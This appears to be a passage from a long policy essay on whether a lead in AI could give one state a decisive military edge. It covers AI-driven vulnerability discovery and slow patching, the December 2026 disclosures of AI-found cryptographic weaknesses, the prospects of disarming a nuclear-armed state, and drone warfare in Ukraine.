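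Anthropic's lead was short. Within weeks AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them, the news site CyberScoop reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

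If the agencies are right, a lead in hacking lasts for months. That can be long enough to gain lasting access, because an intruder can leave hidden ways back into a network and use them after defenders have repaired the original flaw.

### Finding is faster than fixing

Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. So far they have found far more flaws than they have repaired. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a repair rate of about 4%, although maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not yet show.

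VulnCheck's figures also show a rise in flaws across all software. By mid-November, more than 100,000 new flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the firm attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, but that share has hardly changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to roughly 1,400 so far this year. A rich company can keep up with this increase, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library in the evenings probably can't. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

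A patch also protects nobody until operators install it, and installing it can mean switching systems off. *Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* (Wright, 2026) reported that when Canada's government found intruders with AI-enabled tools in its networks in November, it said it might take some public websites and services offline while it applied patches. Shutting down is much harder for operators of power and water systems than for a ministry that can do without a website for a day.

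Suppose the leading state's AI finds a flaw, and the best AI elsewhere finds it seven months later. The software's developer then takes a month to write a repair, and a power company installs it a year later, at its next planned shutdown. The attacker has had 20 months to use the flaw. Only seven of those months come from the lead in AI, and the company would have been open to attack for the other 13 even without that lead. This company would gain more from installing repairs promptly than from its country catching up in AI. But the first seven months are the most dangerous, because nobody on the defending side knows there is anything to guard against.

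### Does more searching help the attacker or the defender?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason to think that a surge in discovered flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so any extra flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed. Once both are searching hard enough to find nearly every flaw, the defender has already repaired most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe see a similar pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border that a larger one could cover.

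A simplified version of their reasoning makes the conditions clearer. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender independently finds each with probability *d* and repairs a fraction *r* of those it finds. On average, the attacker has *N* × *a*(1 − *rd*) usable flaws. With 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Share of flaws found | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
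|---|---|---|
| Both sides find 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Both sides find 50% | 25 | 38 |
| Both sides find 90% | 9 | 50 |
| Both sides find 99% | 1 | 50 |
| Attacker finds 90%, defender 50% | 45 | 68 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, more searching by both sides first raises the danger and then lowers it, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. If it repairs only half, the danger rises and stays high. The repair rate in the Glasswing ledger is only 4%, so for now more searching probably helps attackers, at least where the software depends on slow maintainers. An attacker may also need only one flaw. Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws and the defender repairs all those it finds, the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one that still works.

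The two sides' searches may not be independent. If the better AI finds every flaw the weaker one does, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, then an attacker whose AI is only as good as the defender's has no flaws left to use. An attacker that finds 90% of the flaws when the defender finds 50% can still use 40 of every 100, all because its AI is more capable. A defender could close that gap by using the leader's models, but only while it has access to them, and foreign users lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

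Mathematical proof could let defenders avoid the race altogether by ruling out whole classes of flaw at once. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program has a stated property, for instance that no input can make it corrupt its own memory. This used to be laborious. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

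That speed-up may be the best long-term hope for states that can't match the leader's AI, since anyone can check a published proof and use the software. But a proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. For example, the guarantee for one library applies only to single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size. A proof doesn't help if an employee gives away a password, and it doesn't protect a power station that still runs on decades-old controllers until someone replaces them.

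Operators can also keep their most sensitive systems off the internet. This stops most attackers, but Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by American and Israeli agencies, reached the isolated computers of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Isolated systems still need updates, spare parts and visiting technicians, and each of these can carry malicious code in. But attackers usually need agents or a compromised supplier to do this, so a lead in AI helps them less here than against systems they can reach from abroad.

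### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In December 2026 the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption as well as in software. Encryption keeps messages secret, and a related technique, digital signatures, can prove that an update comes from the software's maker. Everyone who uses a weak algorithm has to replace it, sometimes along with the equipment that contains it, because a programmer can't repair it with a few lines of code.

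*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had complied. Unnamed sources in a Reuters article, published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google practically stopped by November.

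On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*, noted the difference in tone, since the NSA's own release called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat".

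In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. This lack of detail caused some confusion, because two days earlier Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newer methods. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) consulted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

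On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that Britain had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

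Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the American government. The companies had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

So the American government knew first, Britain heard through an intelligence partnership, and governments without one may have learned of it from a press release that left out the most useful facts. The NSA may want to make its early access permanent. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to The Jerusalem Post's article, the agency is now considering a rule that would give it the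 first look at any significant finding in AI code-breaking.

The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting weak encryption abroad, so other governments have reason to ask what it does with early access to such discoveries. In this case its public advice should make foreign communications harder for it to read, which suggests that it put defence first. Outsiders cannot check whether it used the discoveries before giving that advice, and a different government could have said nothing.

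A state that turned such a weakness into a working attack and kept it secret could exploit it for years, because replacing encryption algorithms is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027. The NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority British systems is the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so the exposure is uneven. No upgrade can protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

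It is much less certain that one state could keep such a discovery to itself. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they warn that laboratories outside America are doing research too. If Chinese models are about seven months behind in this field too, they could reach the same point in the first half of 2027. A spy might obtain the discovery sooner. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from December that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers. The American government has responded by warning everybody and speeding up the replacement, which makes most sense if it doubts that the secret will last.

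### What a successful attack achieves

Breaking encryption would let a state read its rival's plans, and perhaps send it false software updates, but would not by itself shut down the rival's power grid. Attacks meant to disrupt or destroy have a disappointing record. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) attributes this to a conflict between speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries is more likely to make mistakes, and one who wants severe effects needs longer to prepare and runs a greater risk of being discovered or of damage spreading to unintended targets. Maschmeyer examined Russian operations against Ukraine and found that most contributed little to Russia's goals.

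Part of the difficulty is that cyberattacks are hard to test. A missile's designers can fire it at a range, but an attack on a particular power grid depends on how that grid's engineers have set it up, and a trial on the real system might reveal the plan. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, but few attackers can do this. An operator may also change a setting or replace a machine the week before the attack. A commander who can't be sure that the enemy's radars will fail at the planned time will hesitate to send aircraft that depend on it.

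Using a cyberweapon also destroys much of its value, because defenders study the attack and repair the flaw behind it. If a lead in AI gave a state thousands of good flaws to exploit instead of three, it would no longer have to save them for a major occasion, and its AI could prepare the next attack while the victim recovered from the last. AI might also ease Maschmeyer's conflict by doing months of preparation in days. It would still have to learn how each target works, and mistakes would still expose the attack.

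Ukraine has more experience of such attacks than any other country. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. An hour before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attack disrupted communications, but Ukrainian forces had alternatives and fought on. In December 2023 another attack cut off Kyivstar's mobile service, which had about 24 million subscribers, for several days. From October 2022, when Russia wanted to keep Ukraine's electricity off for longer, it relied mainly on missiles and drones.

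Preparation and foreign help both mattered. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) describes how the Ukrainian government moved its data to computers abroad shortly before a Russian missile hit a government data centre. Microsoft sells such services, but other American companies and allied agencies gave similar help. A country in a dispute with the United States could hardly count on their help. It would need help from others in the same position. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), earlier cyber crises suggest that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

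Russia also had no lead in AI, and each of its operations needed skilled people. A state with such a lead might attack hundreds of utilities at once and break in again whenever engineers restarted a system, as in the hypothetical case of the prosperous country and its naval base. Engineers who still have manual controls and know how to use them could probably restore some supply within days.

Physical damage would last longer. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network, and manufacturers often need more than a year to deliver a big transformer. A country that lost many of these machines at once could not recover quickly. It would still have its army and, unless the attacker had also reached its nuclear command networks, any nuclear weapons it owned. To achieve more than disruption, the attacker would have to strike with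 physical weapons during the weeks of confusion, or convince the target that it was about to.

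## Could a nuclear-armed state be disarmed?

A country that has lost its electricity and telephones can still destroy an attacker's cities if its nuclear weapons work. Nuclear-armed states are therefore the hardest test of the claim that a lead in AI could give one state an advantage others cannot counter, since a state that can retaliate this way still has a counter. For this reason, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether AGI can defeat nuclear deterrence matters more than which country builds AGI first.

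A state could remove a rival's second-strike capability in three ways, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. It could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to crews. Or it could intercept whatever the rival fires back. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, they doubted that AI would make any of these methods reliable.

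Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried, and sets out six requirements that an attacker must meet at once to carry out a disarming strike. The attacker must prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning, before the first explosions. It must find and destroy the victim's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its missile silos, and shoot down whatever the victim still manages to fire. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of these requirements is physically impossible to meet and that the expense has kept them out of reach.

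### The argument from cost

Strategists compare each side's expenses using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on a weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10, which strongly favours the attacker. If the defender had much better AI and could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1. The rival would then spend ten times as much on each additional missile as the defender would spend to stop it.

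Most of the saving would come from cheaper engineering. Manufacturers build satellites and interceptors in small numbers, so much of the price pays for design, testing and paperwork. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of this office work by the mid-2030s and to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, even without better robots.

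The company accounts he cites support a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have to become between two-thirds and four-fifths cheaper. Part of that is plausible, because production costs include engineers' salaries and overpriced components, but they also include materials, welding and assembly.

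*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer analysis by Pimpale, estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival. Only the United States and China could plausibly try. He does not say how large a lead would be sufficient, though a smaller one would make the task harder. He also expected that AI would not complete tasks lasting several days until the early 2030s. The best models already finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of his schedule looks too slow. But faster AI would do much less to shorten the time it takes to build factories and launch satellites.

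### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies search mainly by listening. Modern submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping is making the ocean louder. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals in noisy data from underwater microphones, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, which can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that shine lasers into the sea, which might reveal a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once found. Much of the remaining work is in software, where AI is strongest.

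Physics limits all of these methods. Lasers do not penetrate cloud, neither lasers nor radar can detect a submarine under sea ice, and a submarine that stays deep and moves slowly leaves little wake. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetic detector with a range of 6 kilometres, which would cover about 113 square kilometres. American submarines have at least 20 million square miles of ocean to hide in, and watching that much water at once would take some 460,000 such detectors. Magnetic detectors are therefore better for following a submarine than for finding one.

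Chinese and Russian submarines mostly stay in "bastions", waters near home that their own navies can defend. If the United States led in AI, it would know roughly where to look but would have to search among hostile ships. If China led, it would have to search the open Atlantic and Pacific.

Missile submarines have been easier to track in the past. Soviet submarines used to be noisy, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their patrol areas. At times the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). The Soviet navy eventually adopted quieter boats and longer-range missiles that crews could fire from near home. The United States could not be confident of tracking China's missile submarines in the same way today,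 and a retired senior naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that it could not count on finding them at the start of a crisis.

A defender has cheap countermeasures too. Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead. He estimates that the leader could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take the defender five to seven years even with excellent AI. The defender could deploy decoys and change its patrols much sooner, so that comparison matters most if it has to replace its submarines.

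Even a very high chance of destroying each submarine may not give an attacker a high enough chance of destroying the whole fleet. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60% (0.95^10).

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all of three | Chance of destroying all of ten |
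|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

The middle column matters because most countries keep only a few submarines at sea in peacetime and the rest in known ports, so a surprise attack would be much easier than one during a crisis. A worried government can make its submarines harder to destroy by sending more of them to sea, as far as crews and maintenance allow.

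In practice the outcomes would probably not be independent. Suppose the 5% risk of failure has a single cause, such as a decoy that fools every sensor. The attacker then has a 95% chance of destroying all ten submarines and a 5% chance of destroying none. On average half a submarine survives, the same as if the outcomes were independent, but any failure now means retaliation by the whole fleet.

### Mobile launchers and silos

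Of the three largest nuclear powers, only Russia and China carry long-range missiles on trucks. These trucks are much easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and even commercial ones can pick out moving trucks. The United States plans a satellite network for continuous tracking, with the first launches in 2028. It probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers. China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train the AI on.

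Lalwani points out that crews can hide their launchers under netting or bridges and move them in short bursts at night. They can also build decoys that look and behave like real launchers. None of these measures requires advanced AI. If a country has 50 launchers and makes nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker that cannot tell them apart has 500 targets instead of 50.

Pimpale agrees that metal mesh and opaque fabric over the roads would defeat ordinary radar and cameras, and that a defender could install them within months. He expects the attacker to respond with sensors that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender with sealed tunnels or electric vehicles. The launchers might survive, but they would no longer be a cheap force that can disperse along ordinary roads. In peacetime both countries keep them in known garrisons anyway, where a surprise attack could destroy them.

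Silos cannot move, so they depend on thick concrete and steel for protection. Attackers can already overcome much of this protection without a lead in AI. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that planners used to aim no more than two missile warheads at each target, because the explosion of one could destroy the next. Better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem.

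Aiming a third warhead at each silo makes a large difference. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, an attack on 200 silos leaves 20 intact on average with one warhead per silo, 2 with two, and 0.2 with three. With three, there is an 82% chance that no silo survives. This again assumes that the outcomes are independent. The attacker would also need 600 accurate warheads, and they would have to arrive before the missiles leave the silos.

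Accuracy also affects whether leaders would be willing to attack. If missiles land half as far from the target, a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power can do the same job. By Press's figures, the average miss of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, so a sixty-fourth of the power would now be enough. Smaller explosions set off above the ground produce little fallout. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation in which fallout from an attack on American silos killed between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. He thinks that with further gains in accuracy, a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands. But in the same simulation, the immediate effects of attacks on bomber bases, which are closer to cities, killed at least another four million. To keep deaths that low, the attacker would have to use much smaller warheads on the bases as well.

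Lieber and Press see these changes as part of a "new era" in which hardening and hiding both protect weapons less well than before. They think powerful countries can still keep survivable forces, but expect countries with small arsenals to struggle. Carr and MacDonald, two MIT scientists, replied in a letter that improvements in many technologies do not amount to a dramatically new era, and that Lieber and Press would need much stronger evidence to show that arms racing was nearly inevitable. The evidence on accuracy is strong because it rests on known missiles and fixed targets, but the evidence on sensing is weaker because the targets can adapt.

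### Warning and command

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten. In that time, leaders who want to launch their silo-based missiles before they are destroyed have to receive the warning, decide whether it is genuine and get a launch order to the crews. Pimpale thinks they would need at least 15 minutes, so he considers hitting the silos before they launch the easiest requirement to meet and the one that depends least on AI. Russia and China have both moved towards launching on warning. American policy has been to wait until a nuclear explosion confirms the attack, although the government deliberately leaves its rivals unsure whether it would wait.

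AI could help an attacker most through cyberattacks. It might find and exploit flaws in the software that processes warnings or carries orders, blinding the defender or making officials doubt what they see on their screens. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes how decades of technological change have made nuclear command networks more vulnerable. It adds that several states have adopted doctrines that demand more of these networks, so less damage would push those states towards escalation.

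Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. The American one has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy expects an attacker to need long-term access to the network, and defenders might discover that access and treat it as the start of a nuclear attack. Testing the attack on the real network could also reveal the plan, as it could with a power grid.

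Stopping a government from giving orders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order the commander to retaliate. Winter-Levy describes Russia's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as automatic, while Pimpale believes it leaves the decision to officers in a bunker. Both expect attacks on command networks to delay retaliation rather than remove the threat. The attacker would still have to use the delay to destroy the remaining weapons or prepare to intercept them.

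### Missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles. Each has about a 55% chance of destroying a warhead, according to Pimpale. Russia's system protects only Moscow, and China has no known nationwide defence.

A single surviving submarine would overwhelm all of these. If each interceptor works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them all miss the same warhead is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *W* warheads arrive, *W*(1 − *p*)^*n* get through on average. If *W* is 200 and *p* is 0.55, firing six interceptors at each warhead lets an average of 1.7 through. Bringing the average below one takes seven per warhead, or 1,400 interceptors, which lets 0.75 through.

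The figure of 200 warheads per submarine comes from Winter-Levy, who gives it as a maximum. Pimpale writes of "hundreds" in his shorter article, but his longer analysis gives 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or 160 at most. The higher figure probably reflects the original design of the American Ohio class, whose 24 missiles could carry 192 warheads at eight each. The United States later disabled four tubes on each boat, and it normally loads fewer warheads than the missiles can hold. Chinese submarines carry only 12 missiles. The total number of interceptors needed varies a lot across this range, though the number of shots per warhead changes little.

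| Warheads launched | Shots needed at each | Interceptors needed | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.82 | 43% |
| 90 | 6 | 540 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 160 | 7 | 1,120 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 200 | 7 | 1,400 | 0.75 | 47% |

Letting fewer than one warhead through on average is a low standard. With 1,400 interceptors against 200 warheads, there is still a 53% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, the defence would need 11 interceptors for each warhead, or 2,200 in total.

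The calculation also assumes that each shot is independent of the others. A feature that confuses one interceptor may also confuse the other six fired at the same warhead. Decoys make interception harder still, because in space a light balloon travels just like a heavy warhead. If each warhead comes with nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from it, the defence needs 14,000 interceptors instead of 1,400. AI might learn to tell them apart, but Winter-Levy notes that it would need reliable data on enemy decoys. Rivals could hide that data or distort it during their own missile tests.

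Pimpale thinks AI could make 1,400 interceptors affordable. An American interceptor now costs about $70 million, so that many would cost $98 billion. He believes a company like SpaceX could already build them for a quarter of that price, and that AI could cut the cost to about $3 million each, or $4.2 billion in total. Their silos would cost another $29 billion at present prices, and AI would do little to make digging and concrete cheaper, so he suggests keeping several interceptors at each site.

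Even with the $100,000 interceptor in his cost-exchange example, defence could still cost more than attack. If a $1 million missile releases eight warheads and each needs seven shots, the defence has to fire 56 interceptors costing $5.6 million. It would need fewer if each interceptor carried several small "kill vehicles" to hit separate warheads. Another solution is to destroy the missile before it releases anything.

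Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit a missile in the first few minutes of flight, when it is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads. But any one interceptor in low orbit is usually too far away, so the defence needs thousands of them to have one within reach. The United States studied this idea in the 1980s and early 1990s as Brilliant Pebbles, then cancelled it. The Trump administration has revived it as part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole country.

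Pimpale assumes that 10,000 orbiting interceptors are enough to stop one missile and that a submarine fires ten missiles, so he imagines a constellation of about 100,000. If each interceptor weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, the total is $20 billion. By comparison, the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence.

At current launch prices and the inflation-adjusted costs of Brilliant Pebbles, the same constellation would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion. More than half of the saving would come from cheaper rockets, which do not depend on a lead in AI. On his assumptions, each extra missile that a rival can fire from the same place at the same time requires another 10,000 interceptors, at a cost of $2 billion. Countering a submarine with 20 missiles would therefore cost $40 billion, and countering two submarines side by side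 would cost $80 billion. A superpower might be able to afford this, but its rival could add missiles for far less than it would cost to counter them.

Other estimates vary widely. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes a position between the two sides, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors, and that faster missiles would take many more. Winter-Levy mentions discussion in the United States of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's. Nobody has built such a system, so these are all forecasts, and Pimpale's is by far the most optimistic about cost.

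In his scheme, the first strike destroys most of the weapons and the defence stops the few dozen missiles that remain. He doesn't claim that the defence would stop an intact arsenal. He thinks the greatest technical uncertainty is mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that factory workers have never written down. A state could not hide a project of this size. He expects it to take three to five years, during which rivals could add warheads, build better decoys or prepare to attack the satellites. Winter-Levy adds that rivals could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for instance with underwater drones such as Russia's Poseidon.

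### How sure would a leader have to be?

To combine the submarine and interceptor figures, suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, has already destroyed the target's other nuclear weapons, and has 1,120 interceptors. There is a 60% chance that no submarine survives and a 32% chance that exactly one does. If that one fires 160 warheads, the attacker's interceptors have a 55% chance of stopping them all. If two or more submarines survive, their warheads almost certainly overwhelm the interceptors. Overall, the attacker has about a 23% chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

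Leaders would also have to trust those percentages. Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might wonder whether China had fooled the system. No experiment could settle the matter, because a state cannot rehearse a simultaneous attack on all of a rival's submarines, launchers and silos. The first full test would be the war itself, in which hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons would have to work as planned.

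Strategists disagree about whether destroying nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons is worth much. Many academics think it isn't, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The American government has long pursued damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Press describes a similar disagreement about deterrence. Optimists think a threat to a couple of cities is enough to deter anyone, while pessimists want a threat that would work even against an enraged or desperate enemy. Almost every nuclear-armed state has built its forces on the pessimists' assumption.

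A government that feared disarmament could make its nuclear forces harder to stop, but the measures available would all increase the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might authorise more officers to launch, or set its arsenal to fire automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the order. It might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Pimpale doubts that threats based on fallout alone would work, since most of the fallout would land near the explosion and mainly harm the country that made the threat.

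A secure arsenal also protects only what its owner would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that American territory would remain safe if China won the AI race but could not disarm the United States. But an American threat of nuclear war over the South China Sea would not be credible, and China's better conventional forces could decide the outcome there.

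### If AI advances faster than arsenals can adapt

Both sides of this debate take seriously the possibility that AI progress could turn into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt their arsenals. In Winter-Levy's account, if this happened even briefly, a disarming strike might work during that period. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusions.

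Gradual progress leaves the defender much more time. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to build the necessary weapons and sensors. A seven-month lead would run out long before then, unless the rival's research stayed slower. The rival would also be building more warheads. China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. At about 80 a year, it would add 160 to 400 in two to five years, even without help from AI.

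Extra time helps a country less if it cannot use that time to improve its forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads but hardly any ability to compete in AI, so its arsenal might remain a deterrent for years while the rest of its power declined. Countries with small arsenals would be even easier to disarm. Most nuclear-armed states may therefore need access to someone else's AI to adapt.

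Disarming a nuclear-armed state would still take time even in a very fast AI takeoff. Submarines would still be hard to hear, and officials would have to test new systems, rewrite war plans and persuade a leader to take the risk. Other countries could also see new satellites and missile fields going up.

Rivals of the United States could not see a breakthrough in its software, such as an AI that learned to find submarines in the data the country already collects from satellites and underwater sensors. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI capable of reliably locating missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A government that merely suspected a breakthrough might lose that confidence and decide to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack. That warning could be false, as in 1983, when a Soviet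 satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for an American missile launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the warning and judged it a false alarm.

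## Could machines and new weapons overwhelm a state's conventional defences?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest depend on conventional forces to stop an invader, unless an ally would use nuclear weapons for them. A lead in AI could help an attacker defeat those forces in three ways. The attacker could field more autonomous weapons than the defender can shoot down, make better and faster decisions in battle, or build an economy of robots and factories that outproduces everyone else's. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence on the first two, but no country has yet done the third.

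### Cheap drones in large numbers

Drones caused less than 10% of the casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French study cited in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera and which often cost only a few hundred dollars. Ukraine says that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, 32,739 of them by drones (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). It put Russia's losses in October at 54,400, the most in any month of the war (Powers, *Russia suffers record troop losses in October*, 2026). These are one side's figures for its enemy's losses, although Ukraine checks drone strikes against video.

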